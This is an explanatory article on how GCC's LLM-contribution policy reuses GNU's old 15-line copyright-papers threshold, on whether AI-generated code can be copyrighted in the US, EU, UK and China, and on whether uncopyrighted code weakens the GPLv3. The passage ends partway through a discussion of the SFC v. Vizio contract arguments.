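
### The GNU passage

*Legally Significant Changes*, a section of the GNU Project's handbook, requires a maintainer to get copyright papers from anyone who contributes "more than around 15 lines of code and/or text" that matter for copyright. Small changes by the same person add up, however far apart they come. Repetitive changes don't count, so a contributor can rename a symbol (such as a function or variable name) in hundreds of places without papers. Ideas and bug reports don't count either.

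Before accepting a small patch, the maintainer should look through the change log for earlier work by the same person. If the total is now significant, the maintainer should get papers for all of it, including the parts already in the program. Otherwise the maintainer can accept the patch and write "(tiny change)" after the author's name in the log.

The papers give the FSF the legal right to distribute the work and the standing to defend its licence in court, according to the GNU Project's *Copyright Papers*. The FSF could have trouble doing either if someone contributed 500 lines without signing, but a spelling correction was too minor to need papers.

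### From ten lines to fifteen

The threshold is at least 27 years old. Debian's source archive has an edition of the handbook dated 8 April 1999 and written by Richard Stallman. Under its rule, "ten lines or so, or a few such changes" in a large program are not significant. Maintainers had to keep track of larger changes so that the FSF could register its copyright in later versions. The handbook's copyright notice goes back to 1992, so the rule may be older.

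The 15-line threshold was originally used to decide whom to list in a package's AUTHORS file. The GNU Project's *Information for maintainers of GNU software* (2000) allowed people with fewer than 15 lines of minor changes to be left out, although a series of such changes could add up. Its instructions on copyright papers gave no number and mentioned only "significant changes". Elsewhere, the same edition counted any file longer than ten lines as substantial enough to need a copyright notice.

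Emacs developers noticed the gap in 2002, in a mailing list thread called *Installing patches without getting legal papers*. Potortì (2002) quoted another passage of the handbook, on giving credit, which mentioned contributions of "less than 15 lines of original code overall". When a developer asked how many lines counted as tiny, Stallman (2002) replied that a tiny change was one too small to need papers, and that the handbook gave the criterion. Juanma Barranquero could not find it there. On 4 November Stallman admitted that it was missing and promised to write a section. He wrote that GNU's limit was "up to 10 or 15 lines". The sample log entry in today's passage has the same date, which suggests that he wrote the section very soon afterwards.

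Stallman gave no legal reason for the figure and cited no statute or court case in the passage. In 2007 a developer named Paolo quoted the rule to another project in *Squeak license situation* and offered to ask the FSF how it had come up with the rule. He thought there might be a precedent, but he was not a lawyer. The number looks like a working estimate that GNU raised slightly over time.

In the GNU Project's older wording, "legally significant" described the act of contributing more than about 15 lines. The GNU Project (2008) reworded the sentence, and the phrase now describes the lines themselves. A maintainer can therefore leave lines that would not matter for copyright out of the count.

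After GCC accepted the DCO in 2021, the threshold still determined when contributors had to sign something, but it became less useful. Copyright assignment could take weeks, and in 2013 the Emacs developer Stefan Monnier described the "tiny change" label as mostly a way to avoid the wait. A DCO sign-off takes one line, so contributors had little reason to count lines until the AI policy made it important again.

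### Counting generated lines

Suppose one person sends GCC three fixes of six lines each, all written by an LLM. Under GNU's rule, the third fix brings the person's total to 18 lines, which is over the threshold. If the code were hand-written, the maintainer would ask for papers covering all three fixes. Papers wouldn't help with LLM-written code, so GCC would presumably decline the third fix and keep the first two. But a maintainer could reasonably treat 18 lines as close enough to 15.

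GNU's total also has no time limit. Applied strictly, it would limit a regular contributor to about 15 generated lines for life. If hand-written lines counted too, most established GCC developers would already be over the limit and could not submit even a one-line generated fix, although a newcomer could. It makes more sense to count only generated lines, and perhaps only recent ones. The Assisted-by tag would help a maintainer find those lines, much as "(tiny change)" did for patches without papers.

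A mechanical rename that touches 300 lines is legally insignificant, so GCC's maintainers may accept one from an LLM. But it is hard to make sure the change is only a rename, since Jerry D had noticed unrelated lines in some LLM fixes. If 20 of the 300 lines do something new, those 20 count toward the 15-line threshold.

A dense ten-line algorithm falls below the threshold even if it took great ingenuity to devise. Copyright doesn't protect the method, which is an idea, but it may protect the particular way the code is written if that is original. Ten such lines could be more likely to qualify for copyright than a hundred routine ones.

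Twenty lines of boilerplate, standard code that programmers repeat with small variations, would exceed the threshold if every line counted. For example, each new optimisation pass in GCC needs a block of declarations in a set form. GNU's current wording allows a maintainer to ignore most of these lines. In *Any exceptions for the 15-line rule?*, Morris (2013) recommended something similar to other Emacs developers, suggesting they ask "conceptually, how big is this"? If someone moved 15 duplicated lines into one shared function, Morris would count only a few lines, because the function's body was existing code. In doubtful cases, he advised getting the copyright papers.

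In the same thread, OReilly (2013) pointed out that a person has no authorship claim on lines they moved or copied without modification. That justifies leaving the lines out of the count when they come from the same program, whose owner is already known, but not when an LLM has reproduced them from somebody else's program, because a stranger might have a claim on them. GNU's method measures how much the contributor wrote, so copying lowers the count, whereas a project worried about copied code would want copying to raise it.

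Emacs developers faced a version of this problem before LLMs. Gutov (2013) asked whether a patch that adapted pieces of another package needed papers signed by the package's author or by the person who adapted them. He also wondered whether replacing one kind of conditional statement with another made the code new. If the code comes from an LLM, there may be no known original author to ask.

### What copyright law considers instead

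Copyright law has no set number of lines at which it starts to apply, although It's FOSS describes 15 lines as "the point where copyright actually applies". Courts do not appear to use a fixed line count to decide whether copyright protects a piece of code or whether someone has infringed it.

Copyright protects only original works. In the United States, a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court applied that test in Feist v. Rural in 1991 and found no copyright in an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers, although it had thousands of entries. In Infopaq, in 2009, the European Union's Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract from a newspaper article could be protected if it expressed its author's own intellectual creation.

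Someone accused of copying can argue that the amount was too trivial to matter, which lawyers call *de minimis*. Courts consider how important the copied part is as well as how long it is. In Oracle v. Google, a dispute over the Java programming platform, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright by copying rangeCheck, a nine-line function that tests whether a range fits inside an array. A federal appeals court let that finding stand in 2014. Under GNU's guideline, a contribution of nine lines would not need papers. Google won the larger dispute over Java's interfaces at the Supreme Court in 2021, but that decision did not concern rangeCheck.

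The distinction between ideas and expression matters especially for short code. If a piece of code has only one or two practical versions, US courts generally treat the expression as inseparable from the idea and do not protect it. When comparing two programs, many courts first exclude anything dictated by efficiency or outside requirements and anything already in the public domain. This may leave little of a short function and nothing of a long block of declarations.

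GNU's guideline reflects parts of this law, since it excludes ideas and repetitive changes, but it can count too much or too little code as legally significant. Such errors hardly mattered for the guideline's original purpose. If a maintainer misjudged a 12-line patch, the FSF lacked copyright papers from someone who had willingly offered the code and whose name was in the log. If a maintainer misjudges 12 lines from an LLM, the code could belong to an unknown owner who never offered it to GCC.

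### Applying the threshold to machine output

The guideline was meant to identify human work substantial enough to be copyrighted. GCC now applies it to LLM output, which may have no copyright because US law and some others require a human author. If it has none, no amount of it is significant for copyright, and the policy, taken literally, would give GCC nothing to decline. Linuxiac's paraphrase has this problem because it describes a ban on LLM-produced material that is "protected by copyright". GCC's committee more likely meant code that would be legally significant if a person had written it.

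On that reading, the threshold fits a worry about missing copyright fairly well. Eight routine lines would probably have no copyright even if a person wrote them, so GCC would lose no copyright by taking them from an LLM. Two hundred lines would normally have copyright if a person wrote them, but might not if an LLM did. Whether a person or an LLM wrote the code therefore starts to matter at roughly the length where GNU began to ask for copyright papers.

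Counting lines by person fits less well if the concern is how much of GCC as a whole lacks copyright. But even if all 464 people who contributed to GCC in the year to November 2026 had each added 15 generated lines, the total would be about 7,000 lines in a program of 11.4 million.

The threshold is a weaker safeguard against copied code. A longer passage is more likely to contain someone else's code, so length is a rough guide to the risk. But nine copied lines were enough for infringement in Oracle v. Google, and GNU's counting method excludes the copied lines that would matter most.

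This does not prove that GCC's committee worried mainly about missing copyright. GNU packages have long accepted code whose authors gave up their copyright. Under the handbook in 1999 and 2000, maintainers were to request a disclaimer that put the code in the public domain for small and medium changes. The FSF preferred copyright assignment for large changes, but it could use the code with only a disclaimer. However, it required a signature from the person who could otherwise have claimed ownership.

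The committee may have reused the threshold at which GCC already required someone to vouch for the right to submit code. If contributors cannot confidently vouch for LLM-generated code, whatever their legal concern, it makes sense to refuse it at the same threshold. Binutils' explanation of its own policy is similar.

*What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* argues instead that the old and new rules both determine whether a contribution has a human author who can hold copyright. But in 1999 and 2002, GNU's maintainers took the human author for granted and needed to know whether that person had to sign.

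### Sorting by creativity in the Guix drafts

The first draft of an LLM policy for the package manager Guix, written by Courtès in *Standing up for human crafting* (May 2026), asked contributors not to use LLMs but allowed up to 15 generated lines. The limit was meant to ensure that the contributor had a valid copyright claim. This reasoning is hard to follow for a patch that an LLM wrote entirely, because keeping it short doesn't give the contributor a claim to it. Courtès also reported that Gnulib, GNU's collection of shared code, prohibited generated portions of more than 10 lines, so GNU packages do not all use the same figure.

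The redraft by Tournier (2026) kept the 15-line limit but would also have let Guix accept longer package definitions if they were "evidently not creative". A package definition is a recipe that lists a program's name, version, download address and the other software it needs. Tournier's standard for comparison was the output of `guix import`, an existing Guix tool that writes such recipes from published data without an LLM. He also asked contributors not to propose AI-assisted work outside the package collection.

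In the discussion that the blog post summarises, a commenter called GNUtoo later described the Guix approach as rejecting creative output and accepting mechanical output. Tournier's version also kept the line count.

Creativity is closer than length to what copyright law considers. A test based on it would allow the 300-line rename and most of the boilerplate, and maintainers would at least have to look closely at the ten-line algorithm. It would also address both legal worries, because code with no creative content wouldn't be copyrightable even if a person wrote it, and copying it wouldn't infringe anyone's copyright. But maintainers would have to judge creativity, which even courts find difficult. GCC would have fewer easy cases than a project that reviews package definitions, and probably more arguments, because new compiler code rarely follows a common pattern or has an obvious comparison.

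Guix lists the proposal, submitted on 17 May 2026 with five sponsors, as "withdrawn". This may not mean that Courtès abandoned it, because a draft of Guix's decision process counts a proposal as withdrawn if even one team member disapproves in the final round. The blog post reports only that it "didn't pass", so it is unclear whether anyone objected to the creativity test or to another part of the pledge, which covered much more than copyright.

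## Can AI-generated code be copyrighted?

In the United States, copyright does not cover code that an LLM produced with no human contribution. If a person helped to shape the code, copyright may cover some of it, but no US court appears to have decided how much the person must do. Most other countries that have considered the question also require a human author, but they don't all judge a person's contribution in the same way.

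### The US Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office is the federal agency that registers copyrights. A work has copyright as soon as its author writes it down, but American owners generally have to apply for registration before they can sue, so the agency's opinion matters in practice. That opinion can influence the courts, as Privacy World's *Copyright Office Copyrighting AI Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control* (2025) notes, but the courts have the final say.

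After a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that existing law could deal with AI. People who use AI as a tool keep their copyright, but material generated entirely by AI has none. Anything in between depends on the facts of the case.

In the agency's view, prompts alone do not make someone the author of the result, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. Prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the AI system determines how to express them. The report illustrates this with a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture matched some of the instructions but not others. The prompt had not specified the cat's breed or pose, or mentioned the human hand shown holding the newspaper.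 When the agency ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

The Copyright Office relied partly on older cases about people who hire someone else to make a work. In one of them, S.O.S. v. Payday (1989), a federal appeals court held that supplying the idea for a program doesn't make someone its author, any more than supplying the disk it is stored on does. But in another case, a man who had a printer redraw a collection of maps was their author, because he had specified the result in detail and the printer only carried out his instructions. A compiler such as GCC is like that printer. It adds no creative choices of its own when it translates a program, so the programmer's copyright carries over to the translated version. By contrast, an LLM that turns a one-sentence request into a function supplies most of the code's wording and structure.

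Revising the prompt many times does not change the agency's answer, because copyright protects originality, not effort. The report compares each new prompt to rolling the dice again. Choosing the best result is not authorship either. Law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to walking into a gallery with the idea of an elephant at sunset and finding a painting that matches.

Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, disagreed. They told the agency that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The agency accepted that prompts might one day give people enough control to count as authors, but added that more automation could reduce that control. Coding agents can arguably increase or reduce it, because a developer can give one several pages of precise instructions,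 or a single sentence that leaves it to plan and write the whole patch.

People can still hold copyright in part of a work that contains generated material. In 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that copyright in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* covered its human-written text and the selection and arrangement of its pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which came from the image generator Midjourney. Similarly, someone who creatively edits generated material can hold copyright in the changes, but not in the material underneath.

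Copyright also covers human work that remains in the output. When an artist fed a drawing into an AI system, the agency registered the parts of the drawing that were still clearly visible in the result. A larger human work keeps its copyright when it includes AI-generated parts. For example, a film with AI-generated background art is still protected, although the background art itself is not.

### What Thaler v. Perlmutter did not decide

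The best-known court case on AI and authorship arose from a 2019 application by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler to register a picture made by a system he called the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, Thaler named the machine as the sole author, described the work as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and a federal appeals court did the same in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

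Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether an AI system's output could be copyrighted "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). People on both sides had wanted the Court to clarify the status of substantially AI-generated works, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The refusal left the appeals court's decision in place but was not a ruling on AI output. The Court can still consider human authorship in a future case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

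The appeals court expressly did not decide how much human direction is enough for copyright when a person uses AI as a tool, because Thaler had never claimed any human involvement, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). *Thaler* therefore establishes that an LLM cannot be the author of a patch, but leaves open whether a developer who directed the LLM, corrected it and rewrote some of its code can be an author.

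### The pending case of Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case is closer to what GCC contributors do. Allen entered more than 600 prompts into Midjourney, chose one of the pictures and altered it in Photoshop. In 2022 the finished work, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won the top prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair.

The Copyright Office agreed that Allen had added some creative work, but asked him to disclaim the underlying Midjourney picture. Allen declined, the agency refused to register the work, and he sued in September 2024. He argues that the agency unfairly requires AI users to show precise control over their pictures, while photographers get copyright even when chance affects theirs.

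The U.S. Copyright Office answered in January 2026 in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. It argued that supplying ideas and choosing among the results did not make Allen the author of Midjourney's picture, no matter how much effort he put in. It also said that he could probably have registered his own contributions if he had agreed to the disclaimer. By then the Office had registered thousands of works that people had made with AI.

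Allen's case was still pending on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there is no sign of a decision since then. Even if Allen wins, the ruling might not establish that he owns the whole picture. He is challenging the agency's decision under administrative law, and IP & Media Law Updates points out that the court could just require the agency to look more closely at what he did.

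Two other disputes raise similar questions. In May 2026 Ankit Sahni sued over the agency's refusal to register a photograph he took and then had an AI program redraw in the style of Van Gogh. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a dispute over a popular cartoon character that someone created with seven prompts.

### Applying the US rules to code

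Most of the Copyright Office's examples are pictures, so applying its reasoning to code takes some guesswork. In the cases below, the code leaves enough room for creative choice that a human author would normally have copyright in it.

**A function from one prompt.** A developer asks an LLM for a function that removes duplicate entries from a table, and submits the answer unchanged. Under the agency's approach, the function has no copyright. This is also the most likely outcome in court, but *Thaler* does not settle the question, because here a person wrote a prompt. If the prompt included the developer's own code and some of that code survives in the answer, the developer keeps any copyright in that code. A long, carefully written prompt may have its own copyright, but that copyright does not cover the function.

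The agency's comparison with dice doesn't fit coding very well. It suggests that a function has no copyright after twenty rounds of correction either. But an image generator may produce a new picture each time, whereas a developer can tell a coding agent to keep the whole function except for one loop. The agency itself accepted that tools for changing selected parts of an output can give people more control than prompts alone, and mentioned a ChatGPT feature for editing documents and code as one example.

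A developer's claim to copyright would depend largely on what they asked for. A prompt such as "This crashes on an empty table, fix it" describes a problem and leaves the solution to the LLM. "Move the size check before the loop and split the last part into a separate function" specifies some of the code's structure, and a developer who gave many such instructions would have a better claim. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that claim, at least until one rules in Allen's case or a similar one.

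The agency is fairly clear that a developer who restructures a generated draft by hand can have copyright in the original changes, but not in what remains of the draft. If the developer divides one long function into five, designs a new data structure and rewrites most of the logic, copyright probably covers those changes. It probably doesn't cover renaming three variables and fixing the indentation. It is harder to predict the outcome between these extremes, or to say which parts of a heavily edited function belong to the developer.

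**Human-written code with some generated lines.** If a developer writes 100 lines of a patch and an LLM generates five more, the developer has copyright in the 100 lines and in the patch as a whole, but the five generated lines probably have none. This is the most certain of the four outcomes, because an author's copyright ordinarily covers only what the author contributed. It is also where GCC's policy differs most from copyright law, since under a literal reading of the policy GCC would decline the whole patch.

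The copyright question is even simpler when AI helps with a patch but none of its output is included. The Copyright Office found that using AI to brainstorm or outline does not affect writers' copyright if they leave its output out of their work. It reached the same conclusion about using AI as an assistive tool, for which commenters had given the example of finding errors in software code. GCC's policy also allows these uses.

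### The European Union

EU law protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", meaning that the author made free and creative choices in writing it. In *Painer*, a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, the EU's Court of Justice found that a photographer could make such choices by picking the background, pose and lighting, framing the shot, and editing the picture afterwards. A person can therefore be the author of something a machine helped to produce. But if technical requirements dictate how someone writes code, they have made no free choice.

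The standard does not mention AI, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have applied it to generated code. According to the Copyright Office, EU governments surveyed in 2024 agreed that AI-generated content may qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant", and that purely generated works have no copyright. A Czech court has also held that an AI tool cannot be an author.

The four examples would probably have much the same results in the EU as in the United States. A function from one prompt would be unlikely to qualify, and the developer's hand-written code would keep its copyright. EU law may be a little more open to protecting the function after twenty rounds of correction, since the question is whether the code reflects the developer's choices. An EU court would not have to treat each new prompt as another random attempt.

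### The United Kingdom

The UK is unusual in that a work generated by a computer with no human author can have copyright, which lasts for 50 years under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 9(3) treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author.

On its face, this could cover a function generated from a single prompt. The developer who wrote the prompt arranged for the LLM to produce the function, but the company that built and ran the LLM did too, in a sense, and the section doesn't specify which of them counts. It is also unclear how a work with no human author can meet the separate requirement of originality, if that means reflecting the author's own creative choices.

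The UK's Intellectual Property Office asked in 2021 whether to change section 9(3). It found no court decision applying the rule to AI and chose in 2022 to keep it, without ruling out later changes. The government reopened the question in a December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI. Repealing the rule would move British law on generated code closer to the American and European positions.

Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions, and it is also unclear how they apply to AI. India's copyright office registered Sahni's Van Gogh picture in 2020 with the AI tool as co-author, then issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later.

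### China

A Chinese court has gone further than any US court in protecting work made by prompting an AI. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in *Li v. Liu* that a man who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion was the picture's author and that someone else had infringed his copyright. The court accepted that copyright requires a human author, and it considered the man one because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, which in its opinion expressed his personal choices.

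Allen used about four times as many prompts, and the US agency says those prompts gave him no copyright in Midjourney's picture. Both authorities require human authorship, but the Beijing court counted choosing and refining prompts as authorship. A Chinese court that followed this reasoning might protect the function produced by twenty rounds of correction. But the ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, and it concerned a picture rather than code.

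Copyright law is largely national, so the same code could be copyrighted in China or the UK but not in the United States. This is awkward for GCC, because people copy and distribute it all over the world.

### Albert's argument against a categorical ban

Christopher Albert, the contributor who had used AI tools for many of his GCC fixes, cited the Copyright Office's report, the EU standard and section 9(3) on the project's mailing list on 17 April 2026. He was replying to Jonathan Wakely, who had described a draft policy that excluded generated code, partly because such code "is not copyrightable". Albert argued that none of the three sources supported automatically excluding code made with substantial AI involvement, and that GCC should instead ask whether a person had enough authorship and control over the final result.

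Albert was right that the law does not divide code so simply. None of these legal systems denies copyright to a whole patch just because its author used AI, and the US Copyright Office judges each case individually. Wakely's statement is too broad if "AI-generated code" includes code that a person later restructured. It is much stronger for lines that an LLM wrote from prompts and nobody changed. The Copyright Office agrees with Wakely about such lines, although UK law might still protect them.

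Section 9(3) is a poor example of Albert's point about human control because it applies only when a work has no human author. It does help show that generated code can be copyrighted in at least one jurisdiction. *Li v. Liu*, which Albert did not cite, would have supported his point better, since the court recognized a person as an author for repeatedly directing an AI system.

Albert then went beyond these laws by proposing that the decisive test should be whether a contributor takes full responsibility for a patch through careful review, any necessary rewriting, testing and sign-off. That may be a sensible way to run a project, but only the rewriting clearly counts towards copyright. Under the Copyright Office's approach, a developer can test a generated function, understand every line and promise to maintain it without gaining copyright in it, while rewriting it could earn copyright regardless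 of the quality of the result.

In the draft, Wakely wrote that an LLM cannot sign the DCO because its output is not copyrightable. But an LLM couldn't sign even if its output were copyrightable, because only a person can. The sign-off also certifies a right to submit the code, not ownership of it, so Wakely would need another argument, such as harm to GCC's licence, to show that missing copyright disqualifies a patch. His other concern, that an LLM might reproduce somebody else's code, does not depend on whether its output can have a new copyright.

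A better defence of a categorical rule is that the legal test is hard to apply to patches. When the Copyright Office examined Allen's application, it asked for Midjourney's original image to compare with his finished version. A GCC maintainer normally sees only the finished patch. To decide which lines had a human author, the maintainer would need the prompts and the original output, and would then have to make a judgement that US courts have not yet made. Refusing long generated contributions avoids that work, but it also excludes some code in which a person clearly would have copyright.

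## Would code without copyright weaken the GPLv3?

The GPLv3 can't restrict the use of code that nobody owns. If GCC accepted uncopyrighted generated code, companies could copy it into closed-source products. The licence would still protect the rest of GCC, so the damage would depend on how much of the program LLMs wrote and whether those parts were useful by themselves.

GCC does not appear to have argued that code without copyright would weaken the GPLv3, and its policy never mentions that licence. In April, Jonathan Wakely wrote that generated code can't be copyrighted and doesn't meet the legal prerequisites for contributions, but he did not claim that accepting it would weaken the licence. GNU Binutils comes a little closer, since it wants an assurance that it can use each contribution under the GPL. Some readers of the news coverage did make the argument. One wrote on Slashdot that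 the GPL "can potentially go out the window" if LLMs generate too much of a program's code.

### How the licence works

Nobody has to accept the GPLv3 just to receive or run GCC. But copyright law requires a company to have permission to distribute a modified GCC, and only the GPLv3 grants it. One condition of that permission is that the company license the whole modified program under the GPLv3.

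If the company breaks a condition, for example by refusing to supply the source code, its permission ends. Any further copies it distributes infringe copyright, and the owner can ask a court for damages and an order to stop. A first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the owner's notice gets the permission back.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over model-railway software, a US appeals court confirmed in 2008 that breaking the conditions of a free licence can be copyright infringement, not just breach of contract. Later that year the FSF sued Cisco over Linksys products that contained GCC and other GNU programs, and the two settled in 2009.

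Each of these steps depends on copyright, and so do the licence's definitions. The licence defines "the Program" as "any copyrightable work licensed under this License". To "modify" a work is to copy from it or adapt it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". To "propagate" a work is to do something with it that would infringe copyright without permission, other than running it or changing a private copy. A company that copies only code without copyright therefore doesn't modify or propagate anything in the licence's sense, so the licence's conditions don't apply.

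### A file with 700 generated lines

Suppose a GCC source file has 1,000 lines. An LLM wrote 700 of them from short prompts and nobody changed them, while a developer wrote the other 300. Suppose also that the 700 lines have no copyright in the United States and don't reproduce anyone else's code. A company that sells a closed-source compiler wants to use the file.

The company may copy the 700 lines, change them and sell the result without releasing any source code. The GPLv3 notice at the top of the file doesn't prevent this, because a notice can't create a copyright. But the company needs permission to distribute a compiler that includes the 300 human-written lines, and the GPLv3 gives permission only if the company releases that whole compiler under the same licence. To keep its compiler closed, the company would have to replace those lines with its own, though it could still study the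 originals and use the same method.

In practice, the GPLv3 protects a file better when the LLM's code and the developer's are thoroughly mixed, because the company would find them harder to separate. If the LLM wrote ten complete functions and the developer wrote five others, the company could take only the ten. If the developer's lines are scattered through every function, the company would have to work out who wrote each line, and it would infringe if it guessed wrong. The developer might also have copyright in the way the file selects and arranges its parts, just as copyright covered the selection and arrangement of the pictures in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*.

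Generated lines in GCC may also contain older human work. If a contributor asks an LLM to rewrite an existing GCC function, the original programmer's copyright still covers whatever creative expression survives in the new version. Many patches change existing code, so a company couldn't assume that every line attributed to an LLM was free of copyright.

The GPLv3 would protect GCC less if an LLM wrote an entire module, such as a new 5,000-line optimisation pass. The company could take all of it, improve it and keep the improvements secret. However, an optimisation pass works on GCC's internal representation of a program and calls many other GCC functions, which the company could not copy into a closed product. It would first have to adapt the pass to its own compiler. A self-contained routine, such as one that converts text to numbers, would be much easier to reuse.

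The generated module barely weakens the GPLv3's protection of GCC as a whole, because a company that distributed a closed version of the entire compiler would still infringe the copyright in millions of human-written lines.

### Registering and proving copyright

AI-generated code could still make it harder to enforce the licence for the rest of GCC. American owners generally have to register their copyright before they can sue. Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material in a work and to exclude it from their claim if it is more than trivial.

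The owner loses no rights through the disclaimer, since the excluded parts can't be copyrighted anyway, but a defendant could cite it to argue that they copied only unprotected code. The owner also has to know which parts to exclude. GCC's Assisted-by tag would help, but it became compulsory only in July 2026 and doesn't identify individual lines. Honest mistakes shouldn't matter much, because the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that a registration can survive an error if the applicant didn't know the facts or misunderstood the law. An owner who deliberately hid generated code would be in a weaker position.

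Even without AI, copyright owners can struggle to show which lines are theirs. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux kernel developer, sued the software company VMware in Germany in 2015 for allegedly violating the GPL. A Hamburg court dismissed the case because he had not shown precisely enough which of his code VMware had used, and he lost his appeal in 2019. If LLMs had written part of the kernel, VMware could also have disputed whether a person wrote the lines in question.

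This burden would fall unevenly on GCC's owners. The FSF holds the copyright to so much of the older code that it could easily find protected lines if someone copied the whole compiler. But contributors have been able to keep their copyrights since 2021. If a company took one recent file, nobody could sue over its 700 generated lines. Perhaps only the contributor who wrote the other 300, or that person's employer, could sue over those, and they might not want to pay for a lawsuit.

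Some developers worry that generated code could make an entire program lose its copyright. In a mailing list discussion of LLM rules for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, a participant named Damian wrote that, according to some legal scholars, courts could refuse to recognise the copyright in a work with a significant amount of AI-generated material, and that case law about art already supported this. Damian did not name the scholars. The case law appears to be Thaler's case, which is weak support because Thaler had claimed no human contribution. Where people did contribute, the Copyright Office has let them keep the copyright in their own parts. Damian also advised GHC to get a professional legal opinion before deciding, which is easier to agree with.

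### Public-domain code in GPL programs

GPL programs have long contained code without copyright. GCC's source includes alloca.c, an old memory-allocation routine whose header describes it as a public-domain implementation. Anyone may use the file in a closed-source program, and this has not visibly weakened GCC's licence.

Long before LLMs could write code, the GNU Project accepted a closely similar case, in which GPL programs include code written by US government employees. Code they write as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States. According to the GNU licence FAQ, if they improve a GPL program, their improvements are in the public domain, but the improved program as a whole still comes under the GPL, and there is "no problem in this situation". Another answer says that people may freely use the public-domain part if they can identify it and separate it from the rest.

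Two commenters made similar points after GCC's announcement. One wrote on Hacker News that public-domain code doesn't taint the rest of a GPL program, whose owners can still enforce their licence. The other, a Slashdot reader called allo, argued that GCC contains so much GPL code that the public-domain parts would hardly be useful without it. That argument is good for an optimisation pass but weaker for a self-contained library.

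The comparison with alloca.c has limits, because that file is labelled and is a tiny part of GCC. Generated code could arrive in much larger amounts, often in the middle of human-written files, and some contributors wouldn't disclose it. But the lack of labels would also deter copying, because a cautious company couldn't tell which lines were free of copyright. Generated code may also have copyright in the UK, and in China if someone prompted the LLM carefully enough. A company that sold its compiler worldwide would need the code to be free of copyright in every country where it did business.

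Another Slashdot reader, Junta, pointed out that companies are unlikely to argue that some generated content destroys the copyright in a whole program, because their own products now contain so much of it. That is a good reason to doubt that the argument would succeed or that a well-advised company would try it.

Owners of closed software have less to lose than GCC when parts of their code lack copyright, because they can keep their source code secret and make customers sign contracts. GCC publishes its source code, so it relies on copyright alone to keep other people's versions free. Projects with permissive licences, which mostly require credit, also have less to lose, because they already let companies put their code in closed products.

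### How much generated code would matter?

The GPLv3 would not stop working for GCC once code without copyright reached a certain percentage. If a company copied a meaningful amount of original human-written code, the owner of that code could still enforce the licence. In *Oracle v. Google*, nine copied lines were enough for infringement.

In one group of open-source projects, AI accounted for 6.7% of commits in March 2026. At that rate, roughly 650 of GCC's 9,665 commits in a year would involve AI. If each added 100 generated lines, which is only a guess, GCC would gain about 65,000 such lines a year, or 0.6% of its 11.4 million lines of code. Generated lines would take around 18 years to reach 10%. But the use of AI is growing quickly. If half of all commits added 100 generated lines each, they would reach 10% in a little over two years. Some of those lines would have copyright because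 people had reworked them, and later changes would soon remove others.

These totals matter less than where the generated code is. Ten thousand generated lines would be of little use to a competitor if they were scattered across GCC, but could be valuable if they formed a complete back end for a new processor, even though they would make up less than 0.1% of the program. GCC's maintainers could reduce this risk by requiring substantial human authorship only for new modules, instead of refusing all long generated contributions. They would then have to judge how much a person had contributed to each module, which they mostly avoid under the present rule.

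The company's gain would also be smaller than it first appears, because if an LLM can write a module for GCC, the company can probably get an LLM to write a similar one for its own compiler. Using GCC's module would still save the company the time that GCC's developers had spent reviewing, testing and correcting it, which can be most of the work.

In 2025 and 2026, free-software organisations have written more about related threats to copyleft than about a project's own code lacking copyright. The FSF's licensing staff have examined whether LLM output might derive from GPL code in the training data. In March 2026, the developers of chardet, a library that detects a text file's encoding, used an LLM to help rewrite it, with the stated purpose of replacing its copyleft licence with a permissive one. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit that supports free software projects and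 enforces their licences, urged people not to assume that the new licence is legitimate. Courtès called the rewrite "copyleft-laundering" in the draft Guix pledge, which also cites the SFC's call.

If courts allowed such rewrites, a company could have an LLM rewrite the human-written parts of GCC as well. That would weaken the GPLv3 much more than a few generated modules would, and GCC could not prevent this by refusing contributions.

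### Could contract law fill the gap?

A licence can also be a contract, which doesn't necessarily depend on copyright. The best-known test of this for the GPL is *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*. The SFC bought a Vizio television that runs Linux, and in October 2021 it sued the company in California, as a customer rather than a copyright owner, for failing to provide the source code.

The SFC makes two arguments, as the LWN editor daroc explains in *Is the contract restricted to the buyers* (2026). The first is that customers can enforce the agreement between Vizio and the copyright owners because they are third-party beneficiaries, meaning that the agreement was partly for their benefit. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* compares this to a person who orders a cake for their mother, who can sue if the baker never delivers it. The second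 argument is that Vizio offered to provide the source code and the SFC accepted, which created a contract directly between them.

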